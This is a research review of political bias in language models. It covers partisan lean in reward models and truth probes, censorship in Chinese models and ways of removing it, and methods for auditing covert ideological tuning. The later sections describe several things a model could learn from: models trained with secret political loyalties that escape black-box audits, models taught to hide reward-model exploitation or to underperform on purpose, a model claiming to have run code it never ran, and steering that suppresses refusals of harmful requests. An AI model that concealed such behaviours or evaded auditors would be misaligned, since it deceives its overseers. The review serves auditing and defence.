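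They trained reward models to score correct statements above incorrect ones, using four datasets. FEVER has claims about people, places and things drawn from Wikipedia, SciQ has science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The fourth has 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote. They started from three Pythia base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each combination of model and dataset on five random splits of the data.

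They then scored 13,855 pairs of statements that GPT-3.5 had written. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models, which were trained on people's preferences between answers and differed in training data as well as size, also favoured the left.

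Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean and left its source open. A further explanation is that the facts in the datasets, or the sources that state them, really do go together with one side's claims. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The truth datasets contain political material | Removing it removes the lean | The lean remained |
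| Wording happens to go with both truth and party | A simple model that counts short phrases leans the same way | It did for the machine-written facts, but not clearly for the other three datasets |
| The facts go together with the left's claims | The lean is largest on disputed facts and absent on values | The pattern across topics doesn't fit well |

To remove political material, the researchers searched for keywords and checked the matches by hand. They found it in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of each of the other datasets. This search removes explicit politics, such as the SciQ questions on climate change, but might miss facts whose political association is less obvious.

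A regression estimates a general lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the gap on a topic is their sum. The models favoured the left by 0.07 on climate change, where much of the disagreement is about facts. They favoured the left by 0.23 on labour unions and 0.12 on gay and transgender rights, where much more of the disagreement is about values. On the death penalty, they favoured the right by 0.15. If accurate facts were the whole explanation, climate change should have had one of the largest gaps.

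The models may instead have learned to prefer the kind of writer who gets facts right, which would fit these results better. If the encyclopaedia editors and science teachers in the training text also tend to write favourably about unions, rewarding their accuracy could lead the models to favour their politics too. A researcher could test this speculation by retraining the reward models with the true and false labels swapped, which should turn the lean to the right. If left-leaning statements still scored higher, the lean would come from the base models or from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs. Fulay and colleagues report neither this control nor one with shuffled labels.

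Training a reward model changes weights inside the language model, while a truth probe leaves the model unchanged and fits one direction to its activations. The reward models' lean therefore doesn't show that truth probes would lean the same way. Training probes on the same four datasets and applying them to the same pairs of statements would test this directly.

### Truth probes on partisan claims

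In the closest thing to a direct test, Kozlowski and colleagues applied truth probes to contested claims. Their neutral dataset had 9,192 true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles about geography, science, the arts and people's lives. They trained the probes on all but 1,840 of these, which they kept for testing. They made each false statement by slightly editing a true one, for example by calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy.

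The three kinds of probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were a logistic regression on the whole activation, a probe using eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and a probe combining the model's representations of words such as "accurate" and "false". All three classified 94 to 99 per cent of ordinary statements correctly. The scores of liberal claims fell steeply under the conservative persona with all three, not just the one described earlier, so the result doesn't depend on one way of building the probe.

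Many of the liberal claims are accurate, so their high scores without a persona don't show a political lean. A claim's truth doesn't depend on the role the model is playing, however, so a score that drops when the role changes can't reflect truth alone. Many conservative claims still scored as untrue under the conservative persona, which suggests that the scores didn't reflect only the persona's opinion either.

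The researchers also trained probes on undisputed moral judgements, such as that lying to a supervisor about being sick is wrong, and applied them to actions related to abortion, guns and unions, where no agreed facts constrain the scores. For actions that conservatives would endorse, the typical probability that a probe assigned to "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent under the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 per cent under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

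This study can't separate truth from partisan agreement, because its labels record only which party a language model expected to endorse each claim, not whether the claim is true.

### A four-cell test

A test that could separate the two needs claims of four types, which vary in whether they are true and in which side likes to hear them:

| | Congenial to the left | Congenial to the right |
|---|---|---|
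| True | Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming | Rifles account for a small share of gun murders in the United States |
| False | The US government spends more on the military than on Social Security | Fraud changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election |

Suppose that three probes, all nearly perfect on ordinary facts, give these average scores, where positive means "true". The scores are invented.

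| Claims | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, congenial to the left | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| False, congenial to the right | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| True, congenial to the right | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| False, congenial to the left | −2 | 2 | −1 |

Probes A and B have identical scores in the first two rows, so a researcher who tested only claims like those about warming and election fraud could not tell them apart. The last two rows show that A tracks truth and B tracks agreement with the left. The truth effect is the average score of the true claims minus that of the false ones, and the partisan effect is the average score of the left's claims minus that of the right's. Probe A has a truth effect of 4 and a partisan effect of 0, while probe B has a truth effect of 0 and a partisan effect of 4.

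For probe C, the truth effect is 4 and the partisan effect is 2. It gives every true claim a positive score and every false claim a negative one, so its perfect accuracy would hide its partisan lean. The lean would appear on value claims, where there is no truth to detect. If the same partisan effect carried over, C would score the left's position on marriage at 1 and the right's at −1. A reward model could likewise be perfectly accurate on facts and still prefer left-leaning opinions.

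A truth probe is better trained on equal numbers of all four types of claim. In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and one for side (1 for the left, −1 for the right). True claims that suit the left are at (1, 1), and false claims that suit the right are at (−1, −1). A mean-difference probe trained on only these two types gets the direction (2, 2), which weights truth and side equally. A true claim that suits the right, at (1, −1), then scores 2 − 2 = 0. Trained on equal numbers of all four types, the probe gets the direction (2, 0), which depends only on truth.

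Real claims are harder to sort because the truth labels need sources that both sides would accept. Researchers should use surveys of both parties to determine which side finds a claim congenial. The four groups of claims should also be about equally well known and similar in wording, or the probe might detect familiarity or style. Once a probe passed the test with no persona, a researcher could repeat it under each persona and after a long partisan conversation. If the truth effect stayed at 4 while the partisan effect moved from 0 to 2 under one persona and −2 under the other, the probe's output would depend on both truth and the model's current role.

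## Political censorship inside Chinese language models

Several Chinese chat models contain accurate information that they withhold from users, on subjects such as the status of Taiwan and the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This censorship is easier to study than a general lean to the left or right, because researchers know in advance which subjects to ask about and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

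### The rules and two ways to follow them

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*) and to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). The government leaves companies to write the specific rules for meeting these requirements. Liu and colleagues expect companies to block too much, because a forbidden answer can hurt them far more than an unnecessary refusal.

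A company can censor a model by adding a separate program that blocks some questions and answers, or by training the model itself to avoid certain subjects. The separate program runs on the company's servers, while the effects of training are stored in the model's weights. If someone runs the published weights on their own computer, any censorship that remains must therefore come from the weights.

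Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, censored even when run locally. A local copy of QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of them. QwQ was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, probably because of a filter, although the website could also be adding hidden instructions or running a different version of the model.

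Noels and colleagues tried to tell whether censorship came from a filter or from training without access to the weights. They attribute error messages and refusals repeated word for word in many answers to a filter, and refusals with varied wording to training. This rule can fail because a fixed message can also come from the weights. When run locally, R1 often refuses with the same sentence, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question".

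### Refusal, deflection and the official line

In a refusal, the model openly says it won't answer. In a deflection, it responds without giving the help the user asked for, for example by recommending official channels or by hedging so much that the response says little. An official-line answer fluently and confidently gives the government's position instead of the requested information. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China and that reunification would surely come.

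Among R1's 10,030 censored answers, 97.3 per cent gave the official line and 2.7 per cent were refusals, so counting only refusals can miss most of the censorship.

Omission is harder to measure. Noels and colleagues call it soft censorship, and count it when a model's description of a political figure leaves out a merit or a crime that most other models mention. Their measure depends on which models they compare. If many of them are American, the standard becomes what American models usually mention.

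### What Chinese models refuse

Liu and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max), four American models and two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful on one of 18 topics, such as pension reform. The citizen wants either to organise other people or to write something alone, and either supports or opposes the government's policy. Each request is set in a Chinese city, a city in a foreign democracy or an invented city. That makes 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests, and the three versions of each request are nearly identical apart from the place.

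| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked to help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it withheld the plan and directed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the difference. The American models also became more cautious about China, but much less so.

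The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people and 32.6 per cent of requests to write something alone. Organising also raised refusals for supporters of the government, from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent, but raised them by only 8 percentage points for non-political events such as a charity book drive. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

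The models refused more requests than that pattern would predict. Averaged over the three kinds of place, they refused 42 per cent of requests to write criticism that didn't try to organise anyone. Even if they refused every such request about China, they must also have refused at least one in eight of those about other places. When asked only to classify these requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as not organising anyone 95.2 per cent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests about organising in China. The other three could tell criticism from organising, but didn't consistently base their refusals on that distinction.

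Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. Deflections made up 23.0 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers, compared with 2.2 per cent in English. The effect of organising was almost unchanged, at 29.2 points in Chinese and 27.1 in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 20 points, down from 62 in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary.

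The evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics as a whole is weaker. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger on political requests than on other harmful ones. But this difference was not statistically significant (randomisation test, p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment that changes only the place is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. However, it can't show whether the censorship is in the model or in a company's filter, because the researchers counted blocks by the filter as refusals.

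Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3 per cent of about 156,000 answers were refusals. Censorship was mostly aimed at the provider's home audience, and some models had much higher rates for domestic figures. It also occurred in models from outside China. The language of the training text may matter too. The paper cites earlier research in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese.

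### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights

Naseh and colleagues built their set of questions from Reddit and Twitter posts and questions written by GPT-4o, on topics drawn from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They removed every question that any of three American models treated as harmful. R1 is a reasoning model and normally writes out its thinking before it answers, but on the questions it censored, it left its reasoning empty and went straight to the official line or a refusal.

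In a separate set of 30 questions on each of 96 topics, R1 censored every answer on 66 topics and more than 90 per cent of answers on 86. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of the late 1950s.

The researchers also translated the original questions, and R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. The English rate is 100 per cent by design, so it can't be fairly compared with the others, but the difference between Chinese and Farsi suggests that the training transferred unevenly across languages.

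DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4 per cent of the same questions. Some drop from R1's rate was inevitable, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed. But R1 also had high rates on the balanced set, so much of its censorship probably came from training after V3.

R1 showed no censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles. Its censorship seems to depend more on whether the model is asked a direct question than on the subject.

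### Whether smaller models inherit it

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek released six distilled versions of R1, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Two other studies tested some of these, and their results conflict with those of Naseh and colleagues. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) used existing sets of questions considered likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for topics that a model refuses to discuss.

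| Study | Distilled models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Six, built on Qwen and Llama | 10,030 that R1 had censored | 0.15 to 0.30% censored |
| Cyberey and Evans | Three, built on Qwen | 1,455 | 25 to 44% refused, 60 to 75% answered without reasoning |
| Rager and colleagues | One, built on Llama 3.3 70B | Generated during the search | Refusals on Taiwan, protests, human rights and other Chinese topics |

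The questions explain part of the conflict. Naseh and colleagues found that many questions in an existing set on Chinese topics were harmful in themselves, and that an OpenAI model refused 83 per cent of them. Harmfulness can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled models refused sensitive questions more often than plainly harmful ones.

How the researchers started the model's reply may account for more. Distilled models skip their reasoning by ending it immediately, and DeepSeek recommends beginning the reply with a line break to prevent this. Cyberey and Evans left the line break out. If Naseh and colleagues included it, it would have suppressed much of the behaviour they were counting.

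The Llama-based model provides the best evidence that distillation can pass on censorship. In Rager and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions on the Chinese topics, but the version that DeepSeek trained further refused to, so the censorship must have come from that training. Some of the censorship in the Qwen-based versions could have come from Qwen.

A model can learn to censor from little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, but the censorship spread to other Chinese topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

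### Whether the withheld knowledge is still there

One of QwQ's 13 refusals shows directly that the model had the information it withheld. When asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, QwQ produced reasoning that covered the protests, the declaration of martial law, the arrival of troops and the deaths. The reasoning then included a reminder not to discuss the subject, and the model told the user that the subject was too sensitive.

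R1 leaves its reasoning empty when it censors a question, so researchers have to change its behaviour to find out what information the model contains. When Naseh and colleagues got R1 to reason first, it fully answered 97.86 per cent of the questions it had censored. In 202 of the remaining cases, it reasoned and then refused.

Rager and colleagues used a similar approach to get models to list their own forbidden topics. They first tried it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model with published safety training data, and recovered 83 per cent of the topics it had learned to refuse. Asking the model directly recovered 77 per cent, so the method helped little there. It helped more with the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1, where it found the Chinese topics that direct questions missed. The resulting list can't show whether DeepSeek intended each refusal or whether some spread from related training.

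They also measured how often empty reasoning and refusal occurred together. In a balanced set of 300 answers from the distilled R1, 96 per cent of refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60 per cent of the answers with empty reasoning were refusals. This means that nearly two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals also had empty reasoning. Some of these were short answers and others gave the official line. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals, so skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself.

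Cyberey and Evans found a direction for this behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. For each prompt, they took the probability that the model would end its reasoning at once and subtracted the probability that it would start reasoning normally. They weighted the activations by this difference to compute the direction, much like the mean-difference directions for party. Prompts that made the model skip its reasoning scored high along the direction. On average, politically sensitive prompts scored highest, followed by harmful ones and then harmless ones.

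When steered against the direction, the model explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, citing political suppression and government censorship. This is reasonable evidence that training had hidden the information without deleting it. But the evidence is limited to selected examples, and fluent text about 1989 could still contain invented details.

All of these results depend on getting a model to answer. A more direct test would examine its activations while it refuses. A researcher could train a truth probe on undisputed history, then apply it during a refusal to true and false statements about 1989. If the true statements still scored higher, the model would be representing the facts it does not state, though the role it is playing could also affect the scores.

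### Features that only one model has

Searching for censorship usually requires a list of sensitive subjects. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a way to find it without such a list, by comparing a Chinese model with an American one. The method reserves one part of the crosscoder's dictionary for features that only the Chinese model can use and another for features that only the American model can use. The remaining features must help rebuild both models' activations.

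A comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used a modified crosscoder, with some features reserved for each model. Those reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and several narrower ones for pro-China narratives. Steering along the Communist Party feature turned censorship and agreement with the Chinese government on or off. A standard crosscoder found only one such feature, and it was less specific to Qwen. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Steering towards it made Llama assert that the United States is superior, but steering away from it had no clear effect.

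The researchers found a party-alignment feature again when they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an American open model, with a distilled DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen3-8B, which makes this weaker confirmation than it seems.

A feature in the reserved part isn't necessarily unique to one model. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. To check real features, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate each one into the other model's activations, then judged whether steering had the same effect there. Transfer failed more often for features from the reserved parts than for those from a standard crosscoder.

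Qwen probably differs from Llama more in habit than in knowledge. Llama's training data surely included the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and the model could presumably state it on request. The Qwen feature seems to represent giving that position by default, as the model's own answer.

### Removing censorship by retraining or by steering

The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship and called the result R1 1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions, and Perplexity reports that the model kept R1's reasoning ability.

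R1 1776 may have lost some factual accuracy. In one answer, it wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, which was made to reason. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58.2 per cent of cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 62.5 per cent. The difference is too large to be chance in a sample of 600, but both judges are language models and could make mistakes about obscure dissidents. They also had to pick the more accurate answer each time, so the figures don't show how many errors R1 or R1 1776 made.

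The retraining was also fragile in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of the model. Rager and colleagues tested this version at its usual precision and after quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. The quantised version refused ten groups of Chinese topics that the unrounded version answered, and it again skipped its reasoning. Perplexity's public service had been running a quantised version, which the company corrected by April 2025. If rounding the weights can bring the refusals back, the retraining had probably suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, as tuning seems to do with partisan behaviour in Llama.

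Steering, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. Cyberey and Evans adjusted the steering strength for each prompt to avoid steering more than necessary when the model would answer anyway. Steering against the suppression direction made the model much more likely to reason normally, but they measured this by the next token and by examples. The main text reports no test of whether the steered answers were accurate or whether the model's other skills declined. Research on other models gives reason to expect some side effects.

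They also found a general refusal direction in eight chat models, and steering against it made most of them much more likely to answer harmful requests.

On present evidence, retraining removes censorship more completely than steering, which takes less compute but is less well tested. Making the original R1 reason before answering also took little compute and left fewer than 3 per cent of its answers censored. Its better results against R1 1776 suggest that the original weights still contain good information about many censored subjects.

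### Whether an uncensored model is neutral

Steering a model to stop refusing can also shift the stance of its answers. In Cyberey and Evans's example on Taiwan, the shift was gradual. Without steering, the distilled model skipped its reasoning and upheld the one-China principle. With moderate steering, it reasoned and acknowledged that the question was complex. With steering three times as strong, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

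More steering kept changing the model's position, which shouldn't have happened if the direction represented only the habit of skipping reasoning. The direction may also contain some of the political contrast between the prompts that the model censored and those it answered. The method doesn't show which steering strength gives the neutral answer. Setting the component along the direction to zero doesn't show this either, since that only made the model about equally likely to reason or to skip its reasoning.

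The standards researchers have used to judge the result are themselves political. Naseh and colleagues treated o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1, when made to reason, closer to that reference than R1 1776 in 69.8 per cent of cases. This shows that R1 1776 is further from one American model, but not whether it has become more critical of China or only makes more mistakes.

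*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) uses a more obviously one-sided standard. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and it failed if it contained a phrase such as "One China principle". An answer that accurately explained Beijing's position alongside Taipei's could therefore fail. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, and GPT-5.2 scored 10 in both.

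DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko interprets this gap, along with smaller ones in two other Chinese models, as a sign of propaganda deliberately aimed at English readers, but the test is too small to support that. Even if the only results that differed were four questions DeepSeek passed in Chinese and failed in English, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight.

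Tests of these models need to separate questions of fact from questions of judgement. An uncensored model should correctly answer whether Qin Yongmin led students in 1989. If asked whether Taiwan ought to be independent, a neutral model would set out the main positions, because no answer would be accepted by all sides.

Liu and colleagues' method of changing only the place is a better way to test a model's judgements than comparing them with another model's answers. A researcher could describe one policy, such as a law requiring journalists to register, and ask the model to assess it in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented country. A censored model would avoid the question only for China, while a model that retraining had overcorrected would condemn the law more harshly in China than in the invented country.

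## Detecting covert ideological tuning from a model's internals

Researchers could study censorship in Chinese models because they knew which subjects to ask about. But a developer, or the new owner of a model, could secretly train it to favour a party or cause on a few subjects, or only for some users. An outside auditor would have to look for a slant without knowing its subject, its direction, or whether it exists. The model's activations might help, because they could contain signs of the tuning even when the answers look normal.

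### Why output tests can miss a slant

A slanted answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer to a matching request. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made identical requests about matched subjects from the two sides, such as Obama and Reagan. In their main example, a leading commercial model listed Christianity's harms at length but declined to attack Islam in the same way and offered a narrower critique. Read separately, the first answer would pass as ordinary helpfulness and the second as ordinary caution.

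GPT-5.5 rated how evenly each model treated the two sides, with 100 per cent meaning no visible difference. The commercial models scored between about 25 and 47 per cent, and GPT-5.5 itself scored 38. Uneven treatment is so common that it is weak evidence of deliberate tuning. The pairs also help only if the auditor includes the right subject.

A slant aimed at some users is even harder to find. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* found that models use politicized cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, to infer a person's politics. A developer could train a model to shift its answers when such cues appear, and an auditor who typed bare policy questions would never trigger the shift. The study shows that models can get the information they would need to do this, but it didn't observe any chatbot doing it.

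In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 a narrow trigger of this kind, training them to favour one politician only with users whose extreme views would benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar ones that didn't.

The researchers then tried five prompting techniques to get the models to reveal the secret loyalty, from asking directly to having the model write the user's side of the conversation. None worked when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or even when the auditor knew what triggered this one. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, success rates ranged from 0 to 17 per cent across the three models and five techniques.

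Output tests can raise false alarms too. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, it elicited the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect covert tuning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo play a Democrat or a Republican while it answered the Political Compass questions. When told to hide its political identity, the model never mentioned it in its reasoning, yet the identity changed its answers roughly as much as it did without that instruction, or more. This was an old model following an instruction, so the result shows only that such concealment is possible.

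### What an auditor must hold

The internal methods differ in what they require and in how much the auditor must guess beforehand.

| Method | What the auditor must hold | What the auditor must already suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe read during answers | The model's weights and labelled political text | The kind of slant, such as left or right |
| Search of sparse autoencoder features | The weights and a dictionary for that model | Nothing specific |
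| Comparison of activations | The weights of the model and of an earlier version | Nothing specific |
| Crosscoder | The weights of both models, a large body of text and the computing power to train a dictionary | Nothing specific |

### Reading a probe while the model answers

An auditor could train a probe like Tam's on labelled tweets, run it while the model answers policy questions, and look for subjects with unusual readings. Comparing the probe's readings after conversations with users of different parties could reveal a slant aimed at some users. This needs only one model, and the auditor can easily try thousands of questions.

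In *The Neutral Mask*, a probe scored Llama's balanced answers as Republican partly because of their formal style. An auditor relying only on that probe might have wrongly accused Meta of tuning the model to the right.

Comparing readings within one model is safer, because a constant offset cancels out. Style can still vary between subjects, so the auditor would need to repeat the earlier check of rewriting the texts in one plain style. Even then, a high reading may mean only that the model is summarising a conservative argument.

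### Searching for unexpected features

A probe can detect only the concepts its training labels describe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are most useful when a researcher can't name the concept in advance. They concede that simpler methods usually work better for known concepts. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using raw activations.

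An auditor would run everyday requests through the model, list the features that fire, and look for political ones where they don't belong. For example, a feature for attacks on one party that fired on questions about pensions would be worth following up. Peng and colleagues name auditing as a use for this kind of search, but the successes they describe in detail come from other tasks, such as finding which concepts predict partisanship in congressional speeches.

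False alarms come mostly from misleading feature labels. Tam's "social justice" feature also fired on a prompt about breakfast, so an auditor who trusted its label might report left-wing content in breakfast advice. An auditor could also miss a real slant, because a dictionary trained before the covert tuning, or on unsuitable text, may have no feature for it.

### Comparing activations before and after tuning

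If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, differences between the two versions can point to what the tuning was about. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both versions. At each of the first few tokens they computed

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

where h is the activation at the middle layer. Suppose that the differences on a recipe, a match report and a manual are (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), (1.1, −0.2, 0.3) and (1.0, −0.1, −0.1). The average is (1, 0, 0). The parts that depend on the text cancel, and what remains is a constant shift that the tuning added to everything.

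The researchers interpreted δ by inserting it into a short prompt to see which words the model linked to it, and by steering with it while the model handled ordinary requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking instead.

The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, all given narrow extra training. An agent built on GPT-5 received the method's results, could put up to five prompts to the models, and had to say what the training was for. It got the broad aim right for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent without the method's results, which could use 50 prompts. Naming the topic could be enough to count as correct here. When a detailed description was required, the figures fell to 30 and 1 per cent.

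The auditor can use the base model, before any instruction tuning, as the reference instead of the version from just before the covert tuning. In a test with five sets of false facts in two model families, the method worked about as well either way. But it counts every difference from the reference as a change, including harmless ones. For example, instruction tuning raised Llama's average score on Tam's partisan direction, at least partly through style.

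### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder can list the features that tuning seems to have added, but some of them may already have been in the original model. If one of those concerned arguments against gun control, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the developer had put it there.

Minder and Dumas devised a check for this. Let f(x) be how strongly the feature fires on text x, d its direction in the tuned model, and e(x) the part of a model's activation that the crosscoder failed to explain without that feature. The check finds the multiplier β for which β × f(x) × d fits e(x) best:

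β = Σ f(x) (d · e(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

Suppose that d has length 1 and the feature fires with a value of 2 on two texts. If e(x) has a component of 2 along d on both texts in the tuned model, then β = (4 + 4)/8 = 1. If the component in the base model is 0.2, the base model's β is 0.1, and the feature is close to new. If the component is 1.6, β is 0.8, and the base model already had most of the feature. Minder and Dumas set the limit for the ratio of the base model's β to the tuned model's at 0.2, and add a second check for concepts that the crosscoder has split in two. A feature that passes both checks shows only that tuning added something, which could be a habit of presenting both sides.

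False alarms matter more when covert tuning is rare. Suppose that 2 models in 100 have been covertly tuned, and that a method catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average it would flag 1.8 covertly tuned models and 9.8 others, so only about 16 per cent of its flags would be correct. A flag is a reason to run further tests on the model, including steering along the suspicious direction, but it doesn't establish that the model was covertly tuned.

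### What audits of planted behaviours found

In 2025, in the best-known audit with human investigators, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers reward models, and to hide that it did so. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know what it was trained to do. Three teams found out, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that directly questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions. In a separate contest, which like the first did not involve politics, auditors without internal access failed to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

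Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. The two political behaviours are a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of hiding it. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then learned not to disclose it, either by imitating answers that concealed it or by a method that also penalised disclosure. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, a generous standard.

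With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needed no internal access, raised the rate to 58 per cent by having another model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents and on imitated denials, where the average rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with penalised confessions, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with internal tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often chased false leads or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess.

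The version of the AI regulation model from that easiest group shows internal access at its most useful, though some tools without it did better:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the scepticism about AI regulation |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 of 16 |
| A model that describes activations in words | 14 of 16 |
| Many machine-written openings to the model's replies | 15 of 16 |
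| Many machine-written plain texts to continue | 15 of 16 |

The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy. An auditor of a partisan model would want this kind of lead. Still, half the runs missed the behaviour even though the agent could see the features.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by trying to teach it. They train the model on examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of the weights change, and a model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They measure this by

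R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the behaviour shows in new answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, which an earlier search had found only with unusual prompts. With 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that the search had never found.

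The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models, including the one sceptical of AI regulation, from the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The training examples for the regulation-sceptical model dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment of AI, so the auditor needed only a rough guess at what the model was hiding. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models whose behaviours showed most clearly and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

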